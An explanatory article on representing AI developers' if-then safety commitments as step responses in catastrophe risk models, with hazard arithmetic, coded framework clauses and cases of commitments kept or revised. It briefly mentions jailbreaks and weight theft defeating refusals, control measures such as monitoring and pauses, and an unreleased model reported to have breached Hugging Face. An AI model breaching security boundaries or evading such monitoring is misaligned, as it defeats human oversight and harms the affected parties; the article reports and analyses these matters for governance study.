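# Modeling AI developers' if-then safety commitments as step responses in catastrophe risk estimates

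## If-then safety commitments and step responses: the background

An if-then safety commitment is an AI developer's promise to have named safeguards in place if one of its models shows a named dangerous capability, and to delay or pause if the safeguards are not ready. Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies have published such promises in documents called safety frameworks. The promises are aimed at catastrophes. The first framework, Anthropic (2023), describes these as harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model.

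Anyone who estimates the probability of such a catastrophe has to decide how to account for these promises. If developers keep them, the most dangerous models arrive later or with better safeguards, and the estimate should be lower. If developers drop them, the estimate should be about what it would have been without them. A simple risk model can represent a promise as a step, where the developer does nothing special below a certain level of capability and makes a fixed response at or above that level. The model also needs a separate probability that the developer will actually respond as promised.

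### One commitment followed through

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In the general form, a developer names a capability X and a set of safeguards Y, and promises not to have a model with X unless Y is in place, even if that means delaying deployment or development until Y is ready. His main example is a model that could walk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon.

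Few people know how to make such a weapon, and fewer still would want to. Karnofsky cites congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus whose genome is public, and adds that others might put the number lower. Someone with the right experience could perhaps coach a beginner remotely by exchanging pictures and video. The danger is that an AI model that coached equally well could do the same for anyone with access to it.

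In Karnofsky's example, capability X is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively until that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he roughly describes this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and says a "substantial" chance might be anything above 10 percent.

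The safeguards Y have two parts. The developer may deploy the model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice out of it, and may store the model only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves). Both parts are needed. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but in 2024 users could still get past nearly any refusal with the right pattern of dialogue, which is called jailbreaking. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the refusals by further training, so even a model that can't be jailbroken is unsafe if its weights can be stolen.

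A developer that cannot yet meet both conditions should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. Since a company would find it hard to delete a model it has just spent a fortune on, Karnofsky expects this to mean, in practice, pausing further development once there are warning signs that the capability is near.

Finding those signs is hard because the ideal test is too dangerous to run. It would give ordinary people the model and some basic equipment, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Evaluators can instead use laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with harmless materials or, much more cheaply, ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that fails the easy questions is probably far from the dangerous capability, but a model that passes them may or may not have it.

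Karnofsky writes that the commitment would reduce the risk if it were operationalized well "and adhered to".

### Tripwire capabilities and the trigger

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls capability X a tripwire capability and proposes criteria for choosing one. There should be a plausible account of how the capability leads to harm. The safeguards should be hard to build, because the developer could simply add quick and cheap ones now. The capability should create a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. It should be described clearly enough that someone could design a demanding test around it, and it should be something that might emerge fairly soon.

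Six candidates came out of this. Two concern chemical and biological weapons (coaching a nonexpert, and helping a moderately resourced state program do far more damage), and two concern cyberattacks (helping a state program, and speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws). The other two are much cheaper mass persuasion and the automation of AI research, which differs from the rest in a risk model because it changes how fast every other capability arrives.

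Developers use different terms for the capability level at which a promised response is due. Anthropic called it a capability threshold, and Google DeepMind called it a Critical Capability Level. Here, "the trigger", written C*, refers to all of these.

### Where the promises came from and what they were for

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, did much of the groundwork. Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023, and thanked ARC Evals for its advice. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general components of such a policy: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability.

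Anthropic's version sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels, with stricter security and deployment rules at each level. If a test result crossed the threshold and the safeguards for the next level already existed, staff would switch them on and continue training. If the safeguards did not exist, training would stop while the company worked out whether the test had been too cautious or the model really was close to the next level. If the model was close, training would not resume until the safeguards were in place. The company planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and set the tests to trigger early, with a safety buffer of about sixfold, so that a model should not pass the danger point between two tests.

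OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December, with four risk levels from "low" to "critical". OpenAI could release only models rated "medium" or below after safeguards, and could further develop only models rated "high" or below. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented Google DeepMind's counterpart in May 2024. That framework relied on "early warning evaluations" and a mitigation plan that would weigh benefits as well as risks, which left the company more discretion than the other two had given themselves.

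Four days after that, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed a common pledge, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep its risk below those thresholds. The UK government had added more signatories by February 2025. By that November, at least twelve companies had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The frameworks' wording has kept changing since, and METR's *Published company policies* lists Anthropic's policy up to version 3.4.

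The phrase "if-then" comes from Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a short consensus paper that later appeared in *Science*. They wanted governments to adopt rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. Until such rules existed, they wanted companies to make commitments of their own.

The appeal was partly political, because people who expected dangerous models within a year or two could sign the same sentence as people who never expected them. The second group would be committing itself to little more than running some tests. Looking back, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its policy was also meant to force the company to treat safeguards as launch requirements, to start a "race to the top" among rivals, and to build agreement about risk when a model crossed a threshold. It judged the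 first two aims at least partly successful. The third largely failed, because models came close to thresholds and no one could tell for certain whether they had crossed them.

### The step response

Written as a function of capability C, the promise looks like this:

R(C) = 0 if C is below C*

R(C) = r if C is at or above C*

R is the size of the developer's response and r is a fixed amount. Their unit depends on the risk model, and could be months of delay or the fraction by which safeguards cut the monthly chance of disaster. A function of this shape is called a step response.

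An alternative to a step response is one that grows with perceived risk, as when a company hires a few more safety staff and tests a little longer each time its models look more worrying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that capability runs from 0 to 100. A developer following a step rule delays for six months once capability reaches 60, while one following a gradual rule delays one month for every ten points. At 59, the step rule gives no delay and the gradual rule gives nearly six months. At 61, both give about six months. At 90, the step rule still gives six months, while the gradual rule gives nine.

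Measurement errors matter a great deal near the trigger. If a test reads two points too low when capability is at 61, the step loses its entire six-month delay, while the gradual response loses only about six days. Anthropic ran into this problem, and it is why the early policies put a buffer below the danger point. A single step also does nothing about risk that keeps rising past the trigger, so frameworks use several steps. OpenAI's 2023 rules had one that blocked deployment and a higher one that blocked further development. A risk model can represent the pair by adding two step functions, each with its own C* and r.

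The step is an idealization. Companies prepare before the trigger, so the true response below C* is not quite zero. Anthropic, for example, credits its policy with pushing it to develop classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for weapons-related content, so that it could meet its own standard. The jump at C* may also be much less definite than the formula implies. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve companies' documents, found commitments vague enough to make company decisions difficult to predict. Still, the step captures the fact that the developer names the trigger and the response in advance, which distinguishes these promises from general good intentions.

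### Hazard and cumulative hazard

To turn a response into a probability of catastrophe, a risk model needs a way to add up danger over time. The usual tool is the hazard, a concept from survival analysis. The hazard is the chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet.

Take a hazard of 1 percent a month, an invented figure, and keep it up for a year. The tempting answer is 12 percent, but that is slightly too high, since the 1 percent in December applies only if the world got through January to November. The cumulative hazard H is the simple sum, here 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is

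P = 1 − exp(−H)

which gives 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The exponential is there because surviving the year means surviving every small slice of it. Cut the year into n equal slices and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − H/n) multiplied by itself n times, which approaches exp(−H) as the slices get thinner. At small values the correction hardly matters. At a hazard of 10 percent a month it matters a lot: the sum over a year is 1.2, which cannot be a probability, and the formula gives about 70 percent.

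H adds up the hazards of individual months, so the effect of a step is easy to see. In a two-year scenario, again with invented numbers, models stay below the trigger for the first twelve months and the hazard is 0.2 percent a month. Then a model reaches C*. For the second year, the hazard rises to 2 percent a month if the developer does nothing, but only to 0.5 percent if the developer makes the promised response.

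Without the response, H = 12 × 0.002 + 12 × 0.02 = 0.264, and P is about 23 percent. With the response, H = 12 × 0.002 + 12 × 0.005 = 0.084, and P is about 8 percent. The first-year term, 12 × 0.002, is the same in both cases because a step response has no effect below the trigger.

### The two-outcome formula

Those two results have names. P_race is the probability of catastrophe if the commitment has no effect, and P_kept is the probability if the developer honors it in full. What remains is the honoring probability, q: the chance that the developer makes the whole promised response and keeps it up until the conditions for ending it hold. The simplest estimate averages the two outcomes by their chances:

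P = q × P_kept + (1 − q) × P_race

With the invented figures above, a forecaster who thinks the promise is 90 percent likely to hold estimates the risk at 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 23, or 9.5 percent. One who thinks it is 20 percent likely to hold estimates 20 percent. Even if they agree on every technical question, such as how dangerous the models are and how well the safeguards work, the second estimate is more than double the first because the forecasters disagree about how a company will behave under pressure.

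The same formula can be written P = P_race − q × D, where D = P_race − P_kept is the risk removed by a kept promise. In the example, D is 15 percentage points, so raising q by ten points lowers the catastrophe risk by 1.5 points. If D is tiny, because the safeguards are weak or because rivals without safeguards are close behind, q barely affects P and there is little reason to argue about it.

Much writing about AI risk leaves out q, which usually amounts to assuming that it is 0 or 1. METR's 2023 case for these policies assumes 1 in one argument. By tying further scaling to tests, its staff wrote, "we should expect to halt AI development" where dangerous capabilities do appear, provided the tests are accurate enough. They added a caveat about the accuracy of the tests but none about whether the halt would happen. They plainly did not believe q was 1, since the same page lists accountability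 among the key components of a policy and warns that voluntary commitments will not be enough. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an online essay in favor of the policies, describes the central idea as evaluation-gated scaling, in which labs "can only scale" as the evaluations allow. This wording describes a promise as if labs could not break it.

Some forecasts do the opposite. Bengio and colleagues projected AI progress from investment in training that was tripling every year and from cash reserves large enough to pay for runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger. Their projection has no term for a developer that stops at a trigger. That was a natural baseline for a paper calling for if-then commitments, but anyone who uses the projection in a risk estimate now that developers have made such commitments is setting q to 0.

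Either extreme may be nearly right for a particular company and trigger. Karnofsky's primer comes close to the lower extreme for the long run, warning that people should not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. Anthropic's first policy allowed for a "substantial loosening" of its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling recklessly, so even as written it was not a promise with q equal to 1.

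## Writing a commitment down as a step response

The formula R(C) takes two numbers, C* and r, but safety frameworks rarely state either, so a modeler has to derive them from the wording. The modeler also has to record things the formula leaves out, such as who declares that a model has reached the trigger and what ends the response.

### From policy text to parameters

The cybersecurity clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good one to practice on. The framework sets two levels for each dangerous capability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model with tools is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. At that level, OpenAI says it will "halt further development"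 until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

The first entry is the trigger, C*. The clause joins two conditions with "or", so C* is whichever one a model reaches first. Neither condition is numeric, and "many" hardened systems could mean ten or a thousand, so a modeler should write down a range for C* instead of a single, falsely precise value.

The next thing to record is how, and how often, the developer measures capability. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment, and an internal Safety Advisory Group can order slower studies by experts. If capability grows by g points a month and tests come every T months, a model can be up to g × T points past the trigger before anyone notices, and the average overshoot is half that. With invented figures of two points a month and three months between tests, the overshoot is at most six points.

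The safety margin is the distance between the test result that triggers the alarm and the capability that is dangerous. It has to cover both capability growth between tests and error in the tests. Suppose the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of five points, again an invented figure. If the alarm is set exactly at the danger point, the test misses a model at that point half the time. An alarm set five points lower misses it 16 percent of the time, and one set ten points lower misses it about 2 percent of the time.

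Anthropic's first policy included such a margin, a sixfold buffer, but the company removed it in October 2024. It did so because the science of evaluations could not yet support a precise figure, according to the change log in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, but doesn't say how much higher the model's actual capability might be.

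Some time then passes between crossing the trigger and responding, and the wording itself can add to this lag. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement is that a model produces a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustains this for several months. If "several" means three, the company will have gone through about three generations by the time this test counts as met. (The other test, a superhuman research agent, should give an earlier warning.)

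In the invented two-year example above, the hazard after the trigger was 2 percent a month without a response and 0.5 percent with one, so each month of lag adds 0.015 to the cumulative hazard. A two-month lag raises the cumulative hazard from 0.084 to 0.114, and the probability of catastrophe from 8 to about 11 percent.

The size of the response, r, depends on the type of response. Safeguards lower the hazard from a model in use. A deployment hold removes the hazard from outside users, but the company's own staff may keep using the model and thieves can still take the weights. A training pause does little to reduce the hazard from existing models, but it delays stronger ones. Adding the three together as a single response will give the wrong answer, because they act on different parts of the hazard.

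OpenAI's halt lasts until the company has *specified* sufficient safeguards. A separate rule requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, and OpenAI decides when they do. The clause sets no minimum length. The halt could last a few days or a year, so r should have a distribution too.

The remaining entries cover decision-makers, amendments and competitors. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees both. According to the 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, so anyone coding the clause that year could have known that its terms might change before they applied. The last entry is the competitor clause, which makes the commitment depend on what rival developers do.

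OpenAI first had to apply the Critical clause in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company determined on August 7 that its unreleased model Astra might be Critical. In the same weeks, OpenAI was dealing with another of its unreleased models, which had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest deployment models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Many other workloads stayed paused until staff had moved them, one at a time, to more secure systems.

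OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, declared that the model met the threshold, 25 days after the company first determined that it might. OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections two days later, 27 days after the first determination, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). A modeler can write this response as one step up in August followed by several smaller steps down.

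### The frameworks in force in December 2026

The table codes three current frameworks using the same entries. The third is Google DeepMind's, which the company tightened in September 2025 and extended in April 2026 (Google DeepMind 2025, page since updated).

| | Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | OpenAI, version 2, April 2025, with later additions | Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
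| Trigger | Known types of chemical or biological weapon; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | High and Critical levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Critical Capability Levels, plus Tracked Capability Levels in some domains |
| Measurement | Company's judgment of all the evidence; public Risk Report every three to six months | Automated tests before each covered deployment, then expert study if needed | Early warning evaluations within a wider risk assessment |
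| Safety margin | No figure since 2024 | No figure; test results count as lower bounds | No figure; some mitigations start before a level |
| Response | Keep up present weapons safeguards; delay only under the competitor clause | High: safeguards before release. Critical: "halt further development" | Mitigations, then a decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Exit | A strong argument that risk is contained, or loss of the lead | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A decision that the risk is acceptable |
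| Who decides | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the case leans on rivals' risks | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Company governance bodies |
| Amendment | Board, after consulting the trust; publication no later than the effective date | OpenAI announced in advance that it expected to update the Critical level | Company publishes new versions |
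| Competitor clause | Delay owed only with a clear lead, or if all rivals at the frontier have strong safeguards | OpenAI may lower safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them | In the 2025 text, adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar rules |

OpenAI's column needs a note on what is in force. In May 2026, the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices meet new laws, and OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of that document. In August, the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

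OpenAI later supplemented its 2025 Preparedness Framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28) offered early guidelines for documenting the safety of each frontier training run and mentioned a framework still in progress. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18) arranged safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release. The posts of October 7 to November 9 on OpenAI's *Safety* news page include no new Preparedness Framework, so the 2025 text is still the one to code, with the later rules added.

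Some of those later rules are steps themselves. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as its Sol model. For Astra, it extended the monitoring to every use with tools. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored, a rare published figure that modelers can use for the resources a response requires. Another rule is triggered by a model's behavior. If an alarm suggests that a model has broken a critical security boundary and staff can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

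Anthropic's triggers have changed several times in 2026. In February, version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set the automated research trigger at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Under the July text, the trigger is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if progress doubles in a way that plausibly comes from automation and looks likely to accelerate further.

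Doubling here means two years of progress in one. If a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. Anthropic also settled a case that the February wording had left open. A model has not reached the trigger if AI tools speed up research dramatically but other sources of progress slow down enough to keep the total rate flat. The rewording makes C* harder to reach in that scenario, and a risk model built in February needed new parameters by July.

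In Appendix A, Anthropic promises to delay in two cases involving "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated research trigger. In the first, it has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It then delays as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, and it delays until it can do the same. Anthropic has not promised to delay if even one close competitor has poor safeguards, although it writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

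OpenAI's clause has the opposite default, so the commitment stands unless the company can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Even then, OpenAI may lower its own requirements only if doing so does not meaningfully increase overall risk, it announces the change, and it stays more protective than the rival. Uncertainty about rivals therefore leaves OpenAI's commitment in place but weakens Anthropic's, which takes effect only with evidence.

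A competitor clause like Anthropic's adds a condition to the step:

R(C) = r if C is at or above C* and the clause's condition holds

R(C) = 0 otherwise

Let a be the chance that the condition holds when a model reaches the trigger. The chance of a response in the two-outcome formula is then a × q, where q is the chance that the developer responds if the condition holds. With invented values of 0.3 for a and 0.8 for q, the chance of a response is 0.24, and the estimate in the earlier example is about 20 percent, compared with 11 percent using q alone. If a forecaster has already lowered q because of competition, multiplying by a as well counts the same pressure twice.

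Meta and xAI set their triggers differently in their 2025 frameworks. Meta, one of the twelve companies with published policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, promised to stop development at its critical level, which it defined by whether its model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe. "Uniquely" works as an implicit competitor clause, because a model that adds nothing to what people can already do with other tools never reaches the trigger. xAI used benchmark scores, and would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries about dangerous subjects and lied less than half the time on a test of honesty. Those scores measure how well the safeguards work, so they are easy to code as an exit condition, but they are little help in locating C*.

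### Scores for the documents, and legal duties

The December 2025 study *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve providers against 65 weighted criteria, derived from risk management standards in AI and from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. No provider scored above 50 percent on its commitment to halt development.

That percentage is a score for the text and should not be used as q, because the precision of a company's document doesn't determine whether the company will stop. The score is better evidence about the other parameters. When a halt clause is vague, the modeler should widen the range for C* and allow for a smaller r.

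The law can also change what a written commitment is worth. Voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI.

SB 53 requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must cover, among other things, the developer's capability thresholds, its mitigations and how it decides to revise the document. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

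A developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only California's attorney general can seek. It can revise the framework without penalty if it publishes the change and its reasons in time. The law therefore penalizes evasion, where a developer leaves the commitment in force and doesn't act on it, but attaches almost no cost to revision, where the developer openly rewrites the commitment first. Anthropic's own rule on notice is stricter than the state's, because the company promises to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect.

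New York's act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it follows the California approach closely, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to write a framework, put it into practice, review it yearly and send updates to the EU's AI Office with a record of what changed and why. Fines are for breaches of the AI Act itself, and can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A signatory that abandons its framework therefore loses its easiest way of showing compliance with the act but does not automatically owe a fine. A signatory that revises its framework owes no fine if the new version still meets the act's duties.

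### An uncertain trigger

All this vagueness about C* has a simple mathematical treatment. Instead of one trigger, give C* a probability distribution, and let F(C) be the probability that the trigger lies at or below capability C. The developer responds at C only if the trigger is that low, so the expected response is

E[R(C)] = r × F(C)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that r is a six-month delay and C* is normally distributed with a mean of 60 points and a standard deviation of five. The expected delay then rises along a smooth S-shaped curve instead of a sharp step. It is about four days at capability 50, one month at 55, three months at 60, five at 65 and nearly six at 70.

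In any one future, the trigger is at a definite capability level, and the delay is either zero or six months. The three-month delay at capability 60 is the average of those two outcomes, so no developer will follow the averaged curve.

The distinction affects the estimate because the probability of catastrophe is not a linear function of the hazard. Suppose the hazard over a year is 20 percent a month without a response and 2 percent with one, and the odds are even that the trigger has been reached. The cumulative hazards are 2.4 and 0.24, which give probabilities of catastrophe of 91 and 21 percent, for an average of 56 percent. A modeler who averages the hazards first gets a cumulative hazard of 1.32 and a probability of 73 percent. The right procedure is to draw a trigger, run the whole scenario, record the result, and average the results at the end. The error is small at low hazards.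 With the earlier figures of 2 and 0.5 percent a month, averaging the results gives 13.6 percent and averaging the hazards first gives 13.9 percent.

Each run should also draw its trigger only once. If the chance that a model has reached the trigger is 10 percent throughout a year, a response will start that year in 72 percent of runs when the simulation draws a new trigger every month. It will start in 10 percent of runs when the trigger stays fixed, as it does in reality unless someone rewrites the policy.

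A developer whose test score is e points too high acts when C + e reaches C*, or equivalently when C reaches C* − e. The modeler can therefore subtract the test error from the trigger and use one distribution for both test error and uncertainty about the commitment's wording. If the wording alone gives a standard deviation of five points and an independent test error gives three, the combined standard deviation is √(25 + 9), or about 5.8 points.

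### Several developers, several triggers

With more than one developer, the total hazard falls in a series of steps. As an invented example, suppose companies A, B and C contribute 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 percentage points of a total hazard of 2 percent a month, and each company's safeguards remove three quarters of its own share. Suppose also that their commitments trigger at capability levels 55, 60 and 70, that their models advance together, and, for simplicity, that the hazard does not otherwise grow with capability. The total stays at 2 percent until capability 55, then falls to 1.25 percent when A responds, 0.8 percent when B does, and 0.5 percent when C does.

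With many companies, each step is small and the total response looks smooth. Unlike the curve from an uncertain trigger, this smoothness comes from some companies having actually responded while others haven't.

Adding up the developers' responses works for safeguards but not for pauses. If developer A pauses for six months at 55 and its rivals continue, the world's strongest model is delayed only by the time the rivals need to reach the level A would have reached. For a pause, the modeler should track the most advanced developer that has not paused, and the last of the three triggers matters more than the first.

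If all developers shared one trigger, the staircase would become a single step again. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that all frontier developers would promise not to cross until their ability to monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better).

Perplexity would be hard to measure consistently across developers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token and makes them look closer to any limit than OpenAI's models do. Until developers agree on a correction, the same numerical limit in every framework would still trigger at different points in practice.

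### When a step misdescribes the policy

A single jump describes the policies of 2023, and critics of the step response can point to newer documents that don't fit it. Anthropic no longer lists required controls for future capability levels, calling such lists overly rigid, and asks instead for a strong argument that risk is contained. For misaligned AI, that argument can start simple but must become more demanding as the risk gets harder to rule out, so the requirement is designed to rise gradually. The goals in Anthropic's safety roadmap are public targets and "not hard commitments". Google DeepMind applies some mitigations before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level.

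The objection is right about preparation and about gradual safeguards, but the error from using a step is often small. Suppose a response rises linearly from zero to full as capability goes from 55 to 65, and capability grows by two points a month. The rise takes five months, and the response averages half its full size over that time. A step at 60 gives the same average, with no response for the first two and a half months and the full response for the next two and a half.

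If the hazard is constant over those months, the cumulative hazard is the same too. If it rises, the step slightly overstates the benefit because it puts the whole response into the more dangerous half. With the hazard climbing from 1 to 3 percent a month and a full response that removes three quarters of it, the difference in cumulative hazard is about 0.003. (These figures are invented as well.)

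The approximation fails when capability stalls partway. A model whose capability stays at 57 for a year gets a fifth of the full response under the gradual rule and none under the step. The approximation also fails when the response keeps growing past the trigger, unless the modeler adds further steps.

Company leaders' discretion over a commitment doesn't make the response gradual. OpenAI's leadership can reject its advisers' recommendation, and Anthropic's CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. But these are still mostly yes-or-no decisions about whether to release a model or continue a training run. Discretion does make the trigger harder to predict and lowers q.

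Discretion over the quality of safeguards does more damage. In AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic of AI companies complained that the 2025 text "isn't much of a commitment", since its sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. Under such a clause, a developer could keep its promise with weak safeguards. In that case q would be high but r would be small, and a modeler who assumed strong safeguards would overestimate the promise's effect.

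A step response is the wrong way to model rules that have no trigger. For example, OpenAI's September guidelines would require safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, regardless of the model's capabilities. The natural way to code such a rule is as a reduction in the hazard that starts on the date of adoption, with a separate probability that the company complies.

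## Estimating from past conduct how often commitments are kept

After specifying the trigger, the response and the exit condition, a modeler still needs q, the honoring probability, for the two-outcome formula. A modeler can't infer q from a policy's wording. The best evidence is what companies did when one of their triggers was met. That has happened only a handful of times, and well-informed people disagree about most of those cases, so the estimate depends almost as much on the rule for counting cases as on the facts.

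### A rule for counting cases

A commitment counts as tested only if a model reached its trigger or the company said it could no longer confidently rule out that one had. A commitment whose trigger is still far off gives no evidence about q, however often the company repeats it, and neither does good conduct that no commitment required.

Each tested commitment then gets one of four codes:

- Honored: the developer made the whole response and kept it up until the exit condition held.
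- Partly honored: the developer made a recognizable part of the response, or made it later or more narrowly than the text required.
- Revised: the developer openly changed or withdrew the commitment before it could bind.
- Evaded: the commitment stayed in force and the developer did not act on it.

Because q is the chance of the full response, the calculation below counts a partly honored commitment as a failure, even though a partial response may remove a good deal of risk.

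A weakness of the rule is that it depends on what companies publish. If a company doesn't disclose a close call, outsiders won't know to count it.

### Anthropic switches on stricter safeguards, May 2025

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model released under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. The previous level, ASL-2, called for training models to refuse dangerous requests and protecting the weights from opportunistic theft. ASL-3 called for stronger protection on both counts, including security that could stop sophisticated non-state attackers.

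Anthropic applied the stricter standard to Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed it. The company explained at the time that its policy required the standard whenever it had not yet shown that a model was "sufficiently far below" a threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company had already taken steps toward the standard while its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still did not require it.

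Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic changed the standard. The old text excused the company from defending the weights against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and a new footnote extended this exemption to any sophisticated insider and any insider working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Critics objected that the exemption could cover every employee with access to systems that process the weights, and that nobody outside the company knows how many employees that is. Some also doubted that Anthropic met even the amended standard, since staff at its data center providers may not count as "insiders" under the policy.

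This case is best coded as "honored", because Anthropic put the safeguards in place and has worked on improving them since. A critic could argue for "partly honored". Only Anthropic knows whether its security in May 2025 would have met the requirement in the old footnote, which would settle the question.

The ASL-3 commitment was also fairly easy to keep. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had been able to implement ASL-3 unilaterally and at reasonable cost, but warned that this might not be true of higher levels. A company may therefore keep a commitment like this one and still drop those that are harder to meet.

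### Anthropic withdraws the promise to pause, February 2026

Pausing was the most demanding commitment in Anthropic's policy. According to GovAI's summary, earlier versions committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required mitigations in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, replaced this with two lists: measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and more ambitious measures it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic now has a duty to delay only under the competitor clause.

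Anthropic blamed the change partly on its tests, which no longer gave clear results. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that they were safe, but passing didn't show that they were dangerous either. Anthropic supported a long trial with real laboratory work, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. The US government had also shifted its focus toward competitiveness, and it did not take the action that Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would prompt.

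The company's other reason was that a single developer might be unable to meet the higher safeguards alone. It quoted a report by the think tank RAND, which described the security needed to stop the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its later safety levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it wrote that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

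A critic could instead say that Anthropic removed its promise to pause just when the promise began to constrain it. The company had promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready. By early 2026, it knew that its models were close to some thresholds, that it couldn't be certain whether they had crossed them, and that it might never be able to build the next level's safeguards alone. Anthropic replies that it acted openly and before its models reached the levels at issue.

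This episode is coded as "revised". Anthropic wrote that capabilities had "clearly approached" some thresholds, and when it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it added that confidently ruling out one threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult". These statements satisfy the rule for "plainly near", although Anthropic has grounds to argue that the commitment was never tested because no model had definitely crossed a threshold without the matching safeguards. A critic would also have grounds to call the episode evasion, but an open change is a revision by definition, even if its timing is convenient.

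### OpenAI and Astra, August and September 2026

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised more bluntly to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" a Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before.

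OpenAI paused only the internal activities involving its Astra model that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and monitoring that can interrupt a risky action. The other activities continued.

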